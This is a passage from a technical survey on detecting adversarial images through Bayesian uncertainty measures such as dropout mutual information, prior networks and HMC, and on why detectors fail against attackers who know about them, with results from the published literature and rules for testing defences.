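A dropout network makes T predictions p₁ to p_T for the same image, and their average is p̄. Predictive entropy, H(p̄), is the entropy of this average. Expected entropy is the average of the T separate entropies. Mutual information, the standard epistemic measure, is the difference:

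MI = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σ H(pₜ)

Predictive entropy is therefore the sum of expected entropy, which stands for aleatoric uncertainty, and mutual information. Three pairs of passes through a two-class network show how the total can hide its parts:

| First pass | Second pass | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
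| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The average is (0.5, 0.5) in every row, so predictive entropy is the same for all three.

Mutual information is also the amount someone would learn about the network's weights from the true label. In the last row, they would learn which of the two random networks was right. In the first row, they would learn nothing, because both networks gave each class the same probability.

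### Ambiguous images and confident attacks

A digit that could be a 1 or a 7 has high predictive entropy even though nobody has tampered with it, so a detector that flags high entropy would raise a false alarm. The digit's mutual information should stay low if the network has seen similar digits in training. Smith and Gal suspect that earlier studies of entropy missed this problem because they tested too few ambiguous images.

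An attacker lowers the probability of the true class or raises that of a wrong one. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, a strong attack tends to put nearly all of the probability on a single wrong class. Entropy is then close to zero, so a detector that flags high entropy treats the image as especially safe.

An attack that makes the average prediction confident enough keeps both predictive entropy and mutual information low. Mutual information is predictive entropy minus expected entropy, and expected entropy is never negative, so mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy. If an attack brings the average prediction to (0.99, 0.01), predictive entropy is 0.08 bits and mutual information is at most 0.08 bits, however much the passes vary.

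Weak attacks such as FGSM don't reveal the problem, because a single step has little chance of pushing an image deep into a region of confident mistakes. In *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017) ran FGSM against four kinds of Bayesian network on MNIST, including one with dropout. Predictive entropy, mutual information and the variation ratio (the share of passes that disagree with the most common label) all rose under attack. They rose in much the same way when Rawat and colleagues added random noise, so high uncertainty did not distinguish an attack from a noisy image.

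### Variance as a stand-in for mutual information

Smith and Gal also explained why Feinman's variance works at all. Written out class by class, mutual information is

MI = Σⱼ [ (1/T) Σₜ pₜⱼ log pₜⱼ − p̄ⱼ log p̄ⱼ ]

Close to p = 1, the natural logarithm of p is approximately p − 1. Putting this in place of each logarithm gives

MI ≈ Σⱼ [ (1/T) Σₜ pₜⱼ² − p̄ⱼ² ] − Σⱼ [ (1/T) Σₜ pₜⱼ − p̄ⱼ ]

The second sum is zero because p̄ⱼ is the average of the pₜⱼ. The first sum is the variance of each class's probability, added up over the classes. Feinman's score is this sum divided by the number of classes, which doesn't change how it ranks images. Up to a constant factor, the score is therefore the leading term of mutual information.

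The approximation is good for some predictions but poor when probabilities are close to zero, as many are in a confident prediction. For the passes (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the variances sum to 0.32, and mutual information in natural units is 0.37. For the passes (0.99, 0.01) and (0.97, 0.03), the variances sum to 0.0002, but mutual information is 0.0027, about 13 times as large. Tripling a class's probability from 0.01 to 0.03 affects mutual information much more than variance. Confident mistakes are the ones a detector most needs to catch, which is a reason to compute mutual information itself. It requires the same dropout passes and hardly any extra arithmetic.

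Variance is easier to optimise, however. Sheikholeslami, Jain and Giannakis (2019), in *Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks*, found mutual information too hard to minimise directly, so they used Smith and Gal's expansion and minimised variance instead. For each image, their detector sets each unit's dropout probability to make the uncertainty as small as possible, and flags the image if the uncertainty is still high. They expected this to lower uncertainty more on clean images than on adversarial ones, which would reduce false alarms. They report better detection than with ordinary dropout, which gives every unit the same probability, but their method still assumes that an attack raises uncertainty.

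### Between two digits

Smith and Gal tested whether mutual information can distinguish ambiguous images from unnatural ones by making images halfway between two MNIST digits in two ways. The first was to average the pixels, which produces one faint digit on top of another, unlike anything in the training data. The second was to compress each digit with an autoencoder, average the compressed versions, and decode the average into an image, which usually produces a plausible but ambiguous digit.

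Smith and Gal blended pairs of digits in two ways, by mixing their pixels and by mixing their compressed representations. Predictive entropy was high for both kinds of image wherever the class was unclear. Mutual information peaked clearly partway between the digits when they mixed pixels, but stayed roughly constant when they mixed the compressed representations. When they repeated the comparison at the halfway point for 3,000 random pairs of digits from different classes, mutual information again separated the two kinds of image, but entropy did not.

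This is good evidence that the two measures respond to different things, at least on MNIST. It is weaker evidence about attacks, because nobody had optimised the blended images to fool the network.

Smith and Gal also used both measures to draw their map of dropout uncertainty, which had holes where the model was falsely confident. Between neighbouring classes, entropy was high and mutual information low, as they should be for ambiguous digits. But the same pattern appeared in large regions far from any training data, where the dropout passes gave similar, uncertain predictions, as if the images were ambiguous rather than unfamiliar. A detector based on mutual information would miss such images, while one based on entropy would catch them.

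Their partial remedy for the holes, pooling several dropout networks, approximates the posterior well only in the fairly special case where the posterior consists of many separate peaks of about equal weight and training from random starting points reaches each peak about equally often.

### Cats and dogs

For a more realistic test, Smith and Gal used photographs of cats and dogs. They took a ResNet trained on ImageNet and replaced its last layer with dropout followed by a new layer for the two classes. They ran each image through the network 20 times, and the layers before the dropout stayed the same on every pass.

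The harmless images were test photographs with and without random noise. The attacks were BIM, FGSM and the momentum iterative method (MIM), a variant of BIM that carries over part of its direction from one step to the next and had recently won an attack competition. These are the ROC-AUC scores:

| Attack | Entropy, no dropout | Predictive entropy, dropout | Mutual information, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
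| BIM, ε = 5 | 0.322 | 0.071 | 0.728 |
| FGSM, ε = 5 | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.557 |
| MIM, ε = 5 | 0.347 | 0.048 | 0.657 |
| BIM, ε = 10 | 0.302 | 0.069 | 0.708 |
| FGSM, ε = 10 | 0.502 | 0.480 | 0.529 |
| MIM, ε = 10 | 0.350 | 0.053 | 0.661 |

Under BIM at ε = 5, an adversarial image had higher predictive entropy than a harmless one only about 7% of the time. Smith and Gal take this to mean that many of the natural photographs were ambiguous to the network, which classified the adversarial ones with more confidence. Mutual information was the only measure that did better than chance on every attack.

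An attack can greatly lower predictive entropy and still raise mutual information, because it can make the network's average prediction more confident while making the predictions vary more between passes. Suppose that every pass gives (0.6, 0.4) for a blurry photograph of a cat. Predictive entropy is 0.97 bits and mutual information is 0. For an adversarial image, half the passes give (0.99, 0.01) and half give (0.85, 0.15). Predictive entropy falls to 0.40 bits, but mutual information rises to 0.06 bits.

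Smith and Gal present the result as support for mutual information, but Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, re-examined the evidence and dispute it. Even at face value, the scores are modest. An ROC-AUC of 0.728 would mean catching about 7% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, by the same bell-curve estimate used for Feinman's detector. Mutual information was also nearly useless against FGSM, scoring 0.497, about the same as guessing, on images whose predicted label actually changed at an ε of 5.

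By the table's figures, flagging low entropy instead of high entropy would work better than the detector Smith and Gal recommend. The ROC-AUC of 0.071 would become 0.929, well above 0.728, and the reversed score for MIM would be 0.952. Ma and colleagues ran into the same reversal with dropout variance. In both cases, the user has to know in advance that the attack will make the network more confident. An attacker could keep the entropy at an ordinary level by stopping earlier or by using a lower κ in Carlini and Wagner's attack.

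### Prior networks

Dropout gives no direct control over where the passes disagree. In *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Malinin and Gales (2018) instead used a prior network, which runs once and outputs a distribution over possible predictions. It can therefore provide the same measures of uncertainty as a collection of networks without sampling.

The spread is a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to 1. It has one positive parameter αⱼ for each class, which the prior network computes as the exponential of the class's logit. The average predicted probability of class j is αⱼ/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of all the parameters. This average equals the softmax output. The larger α₀ is, the more tightly the possible predictions cluster around their average. Adding the same constant to every logit scales α₀ but leaves the softmax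 output unchanged, so an ordinary classifier discards α₀.

Expected entropy has an exact formula:

Expected entropy = −Σ (αⱼ/α₀) · [ψ(αⱼ + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1)]

Here ψ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm. Subtracting the result from the predictive entropy, which is the entropy of the average prediction, gives mutual information. With two classes, parameters of (1, 1) and (100, 100) both give an average prediction of (0.5, 0.5) and a predictive entropy of 1 bit. Mutual information is 0.28 bits for (1, 1), where every prediction is equally plausible, and 0.004 bits for (100, 100), where nearly all plausible predictions are close to an even split.

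A prior network has to learn when to be uncertain, so it needs examples of unfamiliar inputs. Malinin and Gales trained one on CIFAR-10 and used CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures of other objects, as the unfamiliar data. They trained it to output a sharply peaked distribution for CIFAR-10 images and a flat one for CIFAR-100 images. They also trained a second prior network with FGSM images added to the unfamiliar data.

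They tested both against unaware attackers, alongside an ordinary network and a dropout network. They measured the joint success rate, the share of attacks that change the label and get past the detector. They set the detector's threshold so that the joint success rate equalled the share of harmless images the detector rejected. If every attack changes the label and the detector does no better than chance, the joint success rate is 50%.

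The ordinary network using entropy and the dropout network using mutual information did about equally well. Both detected FGSM, but BIM and MIM had joint success rates above 90% at small ε. A rate above 50% means uncertainty was lower on attacked images than on natural ones. So on CIFAR-10, iterative attacks lowered mutual information as well as entropy, which the cats-and-dogs experiment had not shown. The two experiments used different networks, data and dropout placement, and neither isolates the cause of the difference.

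The standard prior network did only somewhat better, with a joint success rate of up to 80%. The prior network trained on FGSM images kept BIM and MIM to a peak of about 15%, although its training included no iterative attacks. When Malinin and Gales made adversarial images on one network and tried them on another of the same type, joint success rates were very low for every type. The false confidence seems specific to the network the attacker optimised against.

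They also suggested flagging any uncertainty above or below the usual range. This would handle the reversal even when the user doesn't know the attack, though they note that the trade-offs of a detector with two thresholds are harder to analyse.

Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, then found a flaw in the original training method. Suppose that people label a certain scrawl 4 half the time and 9 the other half. The target parameters are (101, 1) for a 4 and (1, 101) for a 9. The original loss, a KL divergence, trains the network to cover both peaks at once, which it can do only by spreading the distribution out. The scrawl then looks unfamiliar when it is merely ambiguous, a distinction that mutual information is supposed to capture. Reversing the KL divergence trains the network toward the average of the parameters, (51, 51), which gives a single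 sharp peak at an even split and a mutual information of only 0.007 bits. Without any additional loss term, the change also cut the error rate on CIFAR-10 from 14.7% to 7.5%.

A network trained with the new loss could label FGSM images correctly and still report high uncertainty about them. Informed attackers, with an ε of 30, tried to change the network's label while keeping its uncertainty normal. After 1,000 steps, they succeeded at both on 25% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 50% for the ordinary and dropout networks. The improvement was smaller on CIFAR-100. The tests covered only attacks limited by L∞.

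Most of the benefit seems to come from the adversarial images in the training data. Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, tested four kinds of network that output a Dirichlet distribution, including a prior network that had not trained on attacks. They used PGD to attack only the label and scored detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, where guessing scores 50% if half the images are adversarial. On CIFAR-10, the prior network scored 56.0% at best, falling to 35.4% for the largest perturbations, although they had expected larger changes to be easier to detect. Training all four kinds on PGD images with correct labels, but no training target for high uncertainty, improved their accuracy under attack but did not improve detection.

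### Falling entropy in CLIP

The studies so far used networks trained on one small set of classes. CLIP can classify images into classes it was never trained to recognise, by comparing the features of an image with those of a short text such as "This is a photo of a dog". In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) attacked it on 16 datasets with PGD, C&W and AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, changing each pixel by at most 1 level out of 255. All three attacks lowered both accuracy and predictive entropy on most of the datasets, which means that CLIP made more errors while its predictions became more confident. The effect is therefore not limited to small networks or to one attack.

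How strongly an attack suppresses entropy depends partly on training. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) found that image classifiers trained by reinforcement learning had consistently higher entropy under attack than ordinary or adversarially trained ones. The paper attributes this to small gradients whose direction keeps changing, which slow down attacks such as PGD. But detection requires a gap in entropy between attacked and clean images, and a classifier that is uncertain about every image would have high entropy on both.

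Lu and colleagues proposed a remedy for CLIP called UCAT. They treat CLIP's outputs as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution:

αⱼ = exp((sⱼ + 1) / 0.07)

where sⱼ is the similarity between the image and the text for class j, from −1 to 1. They then retrain the part of CLIP that processes images and leave the text part alone. The loss has two terms. One is the cross-entropy on an adversarial image, and the other is the KL divergence from the adversarial image's Dirichlet distribution to that of the clean original. The second term penalises an attack's effect on α₀ as well as on the probabilities.

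They retrained CLIP on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and measured average accuracy over the 16 datasets. TGA-ZSR, an earlier way of retraining CLIP, was the closest competitor under AutoAttack:

| Model | Clean images | PGD | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.45% | 3.46% | 4.06% | 0.51% |
| TGA-ZSR | 49.91% | 31.55% | 31.28% | 30.52% |
| UCAT | 54.17% | 32.20% | 31.41% | 30.58% |

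UCAT beats TGA-ZSR mainly on clean images, since the two are nearly equal under attack. Matching only the softmax probabilities of the clean and adversarial images, without α₀, gave about 45% on clean images and 29% under AutoAttack, so the extra information in α₀ seems to help.

UCAT did badly on two specialised datasets. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 2.26%, compared with 11.26% for TGA-ZSR. On PCAM, a set of medical images, it was 29.51%, compared with 48.00%. Lu and colleagues explain that these images are unlike the ones CLIP learned from, so CLIP's predictions on the clean originals are a poor target to match.

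UCAT also largely corrected the fall in entropy, which makes the model's confidence more reliable under attack, but it is not a detector. Its loss trains the network to give an adversarial image the same Dirichlet distribution as the clean original. If training succeeded completely, the two images would have the same entropy and mutual information, so a detector based on either measure could not distinguish them. However, the network would also give both images the same label.

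## What happens when the attacker knows about the detector

Malinin and Gales tested prior networks against attackers who tried to keep the network's uncertainty normal. Almost every other detection score so far comes from attacks designed to fool the classifier, with no attempt to evade the detector. Those scores measure how unusual the images from existing attacks look, but they don't show whether an attacker could deliberately make ordinary-looking images.

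### Why an unaware attacker is not a security test

A security test should look for the worst input anyone could find, but a fixed set of attacks only provides inputs that people already knew how to make. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) imagine a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker does not search at random and may find one quickly.

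An attacker who knows about the detector looks for a small change to an image that makes the classifier return a wrong label while keeping the detector's score in the range of ordinary images. Many papers call this an adaptive attack.

Under Kerckhoffs' principle, which dates from 1883, security engineers assume that the attacker knows how a system works, so a company should not rely on keeping its detector secret. Carlini and colleagues accept a small secret, such as an encryption key, if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. The random choices in dropout meet this standard because the network draws new ones on every pass, but the fact that a detector uses dropout does not.

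Carlini and Wagner included unaware attackers in their 2017 study only to show that some detectors failed even against them. The 2019 guide, which Carlini wrote with Kurakin, Goodfellow and others, reports that the two regret not making this explicit and discourage researchers from citing the study to justify testing against unaware attackers. The guide calls success against an unaware attacker "an absolute bare-minimum".

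### Ten detectors tested again

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, counting Feinman's density and dropout signals as two separate detectors. They did not test the two signals together. They ran the L2 version of their own attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10 under the three levels of attacker knowledge described earlier, always aiming for a chosen wrong label.

An attacker who can change an image without limit will nearly always succeed, so the success rate alone is a poor measure of a detector. Carlini and Wagner therefore also measured the average L2 distance between successful adversarial images and their originals, with and without the detector. A useful detector should force attackers to make larger changes, ideally ones that people can see.

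Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported even when the attacker was unaware of them. Attackers who knew about the detectors got past all ten. By Carlini and Wagner's count, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

The results also show that detection rates against unaware attackers can be misleading, because a detector with a higher rate may be easier for informed attackers to beat. One detector retrains the classifier with an extra class for adversarial images. On MNIST it caught 98.5% of the images from unaware attackers, but informed attackers beat it every time with changes only 10% larger than an unprotected network required. Feinman's dropout signal caught 75%, and informed attackers needed changes 80% larger to beat it.

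### Density and dropout under attack

For Feinman's two signals, Carlini and Wagner found the following:

| Signal and dataset | Unaware attacker | Average change without a detector | Average change by an informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density, MNIST | Detected | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Density, CIFAR-10 | Not detected | about 0.2 | No separate attack needed |
| Dropout, MNIST | 75% detected | 2.05 | 3.68 |
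| Dropout, CIFAR-10 | 95% detected | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

On CIFAR-10, the density score rated the adversarial image as more natural than its original 80% of the time, so it was misleading even before anyone had tried to fool it. This fits the earlier observation that it is hard for an attacker to raise a class's logit without making the image's features more like those of that class.

This result does not fit those of Ma and Pang, whose density detectors both scored above 90% on C&W images from the same dataset. The groups used different networks, and the bandwidth alone can greatly change a density estimate. At the very least, a density detector that scores well in one set-up may not score well in another.

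On MNIST, the density estimate did detect attacks by those who didn't know about the detector, and attackers who did know had to change the digits enough for people to begin to notice. Withholding the training data would not have helped the defender. An attacker who built a substitute density estimate from 5% of the data, none of which the defender had used, succeeded with changes of the same size.

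Dropout did better, catching 96% of FGSM and JSMA images on MNIST while flagging fewer than 1% of harmless ones. Carlini and Wagner give no separate false positive rate for the 75% and 95% in the table, so those figures are harder to compare with other detectors. Attackers who knew about the detector succeeded 98% of the time.

On CIFAR-10, evading the detector required a change about five times as large as the attack needed without it. The original change was so small that people still could not see the larger one. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over all 3,072 of them, an L2 distance of 1.1 moves each value by about 5 levels out of 255. On MNIST, by the same calculation, a distance of 3.68 moves each value by about 34 levels, which is close to visible.

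Carlini and Wagner nevertheless called dropout the only one of the ten defences that was not completely broken. They reasoned that the attacker cannot know which units the network will switch off. An image that fools one random version of the network may fail on the next, so the attacker needs an image that fools nearly all of them. This resembles fooling a network the attacker has never seen, which is harder than fooling a known one. On CIFAR-10, adversarial images that transferred between networks needed changes about four times as large as those that did not.

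Carlini and Wagner also tried an attacker who knew that the defender used dropout but had to develop the adversarial images on a separate network. On MNIST, 90% of these images fooled the defender's network, and making the changes a further 15% larger raised this to 98%. Carlini and Wagner took this to mean that, with dropout, full knowledge of the network helped an attacker little more than partial knowledge, though one could also read the result as a failure to stop an attacker with limited knowledge. They considered randomisation the most promising direction for future work.

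The idea deserves that praise, but an attacker who knows about the detector can still evade it almost every time with small, invisible changes to the image. Feinman's results had pointed to this, since BIM-B usually lowered the variance on CIFAR-10 even though it was not designed to.

### A failed attack can flatter a detector

When Carlini and Wagner first tried an attack designed to evade the dropout detector, it still caught 60% of the adversarial images. If they had stopped there, they could have reported that dropout uncertainty withstands most attacks by someone who knows about it.

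The researchers investigated why the first attack had failed. The uncertainty score depends on softmax probabilities, whose uneven gradients had also hampered attacks on ordinary classifiers. The search had stalled even though images that would beat the detector existed. When the researchers changed the search's objective, it found such images 98% of the time. The detector was the same in both tests, so the earlier 60% figure reflected the weakness of the first attack.

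This mistake is hard for a defender to notice. One successful attack is enough to break a detector, but showing that it is secure requires ruling out every attack. When an attack fails, the defender can't tell from that alone whether the detector is strong or the search was weak.

Researchers call the general problem gradient masking. The defence leaves attackers without a useful gradient to follow, but the adversarial images still exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that seven of nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, relied on it. All nine papers had argued that their methods held up against attackers with full knowledge of them. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially, within the limits on the attacker that each paper had set.

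Athalye, Carlini and Wagner trace misleading gradients to three sources. A defence may contain a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. It may repeat a computation so many times that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control. Or it may be random, so the gradient from one pass is a poor guide to the next.

Randomness matters most for dropout detectors. One of the nine defences, stochastic activation pruning, switches off units at random much as dropout does, but is more likely to keep the most active ones. Its designers had tested it against an attack that took a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues used an attack that accounted for the randomness, and it reduced the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at an ε of 0.031, or about 8 levels out of 255.

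Ma's LID detector was also among the nine, though Ma and colleagues had told Athalye's team that they did not intend it as a defence. Ma's team had tried an informed attack, which failed, and argued from this that LID was hard to evade. Athalye's team evaded it with high-confidence adversarial images made without any knowledge of the detector.

Some test results can reveal misleading gradients. An iterative attack should do at least as well as a single step, and an attacker who can see inside the network should do at least as well as one who cannot. Success should rise with ε and reach 100% when ε has no limit, because the attacker could then replace the whole picture. Random guessing should not find adversarial images that a gradient search misses. If a test breaks one of these rules, the attack is probably not working properly.

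The original papers sometimes contained signs that a defence had been tested with too weak an attack. One defence recoded each pixel as a row of zeros and ones and combined this with adversarial training. Its accuracy was 80% when its designers attacked it directly, but only 67% on images made for a different network, so the attack that used knowledge of the defence was the less effective of the two. A better direct attack by Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieves without the recoding.

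### Rules for testing a detector

Carlini and Wagner ended their 2017 study with five recommendations. Most of these sound obvious, but Carlini and Wagner said that most of the papers they had examined followed none of them.

The first recommendation is to test detectors against strong attacks. A detector that reads a network's inner layers caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA images, but the best trained version caught only 81% of C&W images while flagging 28% of harmless ones. Goodfellow and colleagues devised FGSM to illustrate their linear explanation of adversarial examples, not as a serious test.

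Researchers should show that attacks fail even when the attacker knows about the detector. They should also report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, preferably with the whole ROC curve, because accuracy alone doesn't separate missed attacks from false alarms. With equal numbers of adversarial and harmless images, a detector has an accuracy of 60% if it catches 20% of attacks with no false alarms, or if it catches every attack but flags 80% of harmless images.

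The fourth recommendation is to test on more than MNIST. One of the ten detectors used principal component analysis, which re-expresses images as a sum of patterns ordered by how much the training images vary along them. The last patterns contributed far more to adversarial digits than to genuine ones, because they mostly described the pixels around the edge of the image. Those pixels are almost always exactly zero in MNIST, and an attack usually makes some of them slightly positive. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, which has no blank border.

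Finally, researchers should release their code. Carlini and Wagner had no code for seven of the ten detectors, even after contacting the researchers. According to the 2019 guide, rebuilding defences from their descriptions for the ICLR study took five times as long as the security tests.

Feinman's work does fairly well by these standards. It covers three datasets, includes a strong attack, and has public code. But it does not test an attacker who knows about the detector, and its main results are ROC-AUC scores.

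The 2019 guide also recommends testing a detector on attacks that it did not train on. Running both BIM and PGD adds little variety, because the two are nearly identical. The guide also recommends scoring each image by the attack that works best on it. If two attacks each get past a detector on a different half of the images, their average success rate is 50%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds every time. Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could satisfy every item on their checklist.

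In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report that the share of defences tested against attackers who knew about them rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then chose thirteen recent defences whose code they could obtain, and got past all of them.

Many of the original tests reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. They concluded that no standard attack can replace a careful study of the particular defence. Combining weak defences does not solve the problem either. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, combined three detectors, including Feinman's, and found that informed attackers could beat all three with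 changes barely larger than those needed to beat the strongest one alone.

### Whether newer detectors follow the rules

Published defences are still often hard to test because their code is missing or does not run. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, collected defences to test whether AI agents could break them. An automatic search found 1,652 papers that might describe a defence. Removing those without code and those too similar to others left 211, of which they could get only 46 to run. The rest usually failed because of outdated software libraries or missing instructions. They also count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work has shown to be ineffective.

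Papers follow the other rules inconsistently. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tests a detector on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet against attackers with and without knowledge of it.

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) uses "limited knowledge" for an attacker who is unaware of the detector. Carlini and Wagner had used the term for an attacker who knows the type of detector, so readers comparing papers have to check how each one defines it. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) also covers three datasets and includes attacks aimed at the detector, though its main comparisons use ROC-AUC.

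Some recent papers evaluate detectors at a fixed, low false positive rate. *NeuroTrace* (2026) gives true positive rates at a false positive rate of 1%. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets its threshold to flag 2% of clean images, but its three test settings vary only the data and the attack method, so none includes an attacker who knows about the detector. *FeatureLens* (2025) trains on one attack and tests on others, and reports accuracy, F1 and ROC-AUC.

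Some papers repeat the shortcut that Tramèr and colleagues criticised. The detector in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) watches for suspicious sequences of queries. An existing adaptive attack got past it, but only by adding a lot of noise, and the paper argues that any other adaptive attack would also have to add a lot. One attack built for other detectors is weak evidence for a claim about all attacks. Results also vary among defences against printed patches. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), one defence withstood informed attackers and another failed easily.

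A detector from November 2026 meets most of the rules. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, leave the classifier alone and train a second network, the verifier, to recover the correct label from images designed to fool both networks. The system rejects an image if the verifier gives the classifier's label too low a probability. They released their code, used CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10 (a set of somewhat larger photographs), and attacked each detector through its own score. On CIFAR-10, with ε at 8 out of 255, they got these results, in per cent:

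| Detector | ROC-AUC | Attacks caught at 5% false positives | Attacks that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 2.7 | 0.5 | 99.4 |
| Energy (a score from all the logits) | 1.9 | 0.6 | 99.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance, simplified | 0.6 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Logistic regression on activations | 3.0 | 0.0 | 98.0 |
| Verifier | 79.1 | 38.8 | 57.2 |

The ROC-AUC scores near zero show the same reversal that entropy showed under BIM. Flipping the detector's decision rule would correct for this, but an attacker who knew about the change could evade the detector by aiming for a typical score. None of the four older scores uses dropout, so the table adds no new evidence about Carlini and Wagner's result for Feinman's signal.

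The verifier is clearly better, but it still missed more than half of the attacks. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected 21.5% of them. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, only about 2% of its alarms at that rate would be for actual attacks.

The verifier's protection comes almost entirely from training on images made to fool it. Without that training, 99.8% of attacks got through. The protection is also narrow, because all the training images had a limit on the largest change to any pixel. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far limited the L2 distance instead, 95.6% of attacks got past the verifier on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on SVHN, though only 37.6% on STL-10.

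## Whether better Bayesian inference makes detection reliable

Attackers who know about the dropout detector can beat it, but the fault may lie with dropout rather than with uncertainty itself. Smith and Gal blamed the holes in dropout's uncertainty on its crude approximation to the posterior. If they were right, a better approximation would leave fewer holes, and a network with the exact posterior might be uncertain on any input an attack could produce.

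### Closer approximations to the posterior

Dropout is one form of variational inference, which approximates the posterior over the weights with a simpler distribution. Mean-field variational inference is more flexible. It gives every weight its own bell curve and learns each curve's centre and width during training, but it still ignores how the weights depend on one another. Function-space variational inference is newer and works with the functions a network can compute instead of its individual weights. Feng and colleagues describe its uncertainty estimates as the state of the art for images.

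Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses gradients to move through the space of possible weights and collects sets of weights in proportion to their posterior probability, without assuming a simple distribution. If it runs for long enough, these sets behave like draws from the exact posterior, which is why researchers call it the gold standard. It is also very slow. Feng and colleagues put its practical limit at a few hundred thousand weights, while ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, has about 11 million.

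### A proof about ideal models

Gal and Smith, who also studied dropout's blind spots, consider a two-class classifier in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018). They call a prediction confident if one class gets more than a chosen probability, such as 0.9. At exactly 0.9, the entropy is 0.47 bits.

Their ideal model must assign a probability of 1 to the correct label for every training image and for every variant of it that has the same label, such as a digit shifted sideways. Its mutual information must also exceed 0.47 bits everywhere except in small neighbourhoods around those images.

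The proof uses the fact that the model's output changes continuously, so each training image has a neighbourhood in which the correct class keeps a probability above 0.9. If an attacker's altered image is inside such a neighbourhood, the model labels it correctly. If the image is outside every such neighbourhood, its mutual information exceeds 0.47 bits. Entropy is never smaller than mutual information, so it also exceeds 0.47 bits. Neither class can then have a probability above 0.9, so the model can't be confident even if it mislabels the image.

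Gal and Smith count an input as an adversarial example only if the model's prediction for it is confident. Their theorem therefore guarantees that a detector could catch every mistake by checking the model's confidence, but not that the model's labels are correct.

The condition about variants rules out a model that is confident only about exact copies of its training images. Such a model would be safe from attack, but it would reject nearly everything else. Gal and Smith illustrate the condition with an artificial dataset of points on two spheres, one inside the other. A network trained on 50 million such points still had adversarial examples lying exactly on the spheres. If the network were designed to be invariant to rotation, one training point from each sphere would be enough to classify them all, but nobody can write down the equivalent rule for photographs of dogs.

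The argument depends mostly on the condition about uncertainty, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Gal and Smith acknowledge that they have not proved that such a model exists. They also point out that even a Gaussian process can fail to meet the condition, because its uncertainty may rise too slowly with distance from the data.

They therefore looked for signs that a real network comes close. They built a dataset of artificial images of the digits 0, 1 and 4 by decoding points from a two-dimensional plane, which let them calculate how probable any image was. When they attacked an ordinary network, the images became less probable as the attack made them adversarial. An HMC network's mutual information was high where the images were improbable, as the theory requires.

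They then ran the momentum iterative method, the strong variant of BIM that Smith and Gal had used on cats and dogs, and compared it with random noise of the same size. The table shows how often each changed the correct label:

| Largest change per pixel (0-to-1 scale) | HMC, attack | HMC, noise | Ordinary network, attack | Ordinary network, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 52% | 3% |
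| 0.2 | 32% | 23% | 97% | 3% |

The attack did only slightly better than noise against the HMC network, although noise damaged that network far more than the ordinary one. At the larger limit, the altered images had an average entropy above 0.5 in the HMC network and below 0.1 in the ordinary one, so the HMC network's entropy would have given a detector some signal.

The attack was probably weaker than it could have been, because each step followed the gradient of a single network drawn from the posterior, while the final label came from averaging many networks. The attack was also not designed to keep uncertainty low.

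Gal and Smith compared dropout with HMC on real MNIST digits. The two estimates of mutual information mostly rose and fell together, but in some places dropout's estimate was zero and HMC's was not. This is good evidence that dropout causes at least some of the blind spots, and the best support in the paper for trying a better posterior approximation.

### Gradients that cancel

Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) objected in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* that nobody could check Gal and Smith's conditions in practice, because doing so would require knowing every symmetry of the data. They offered a different reason to expect Bayesian networks to resist attack.

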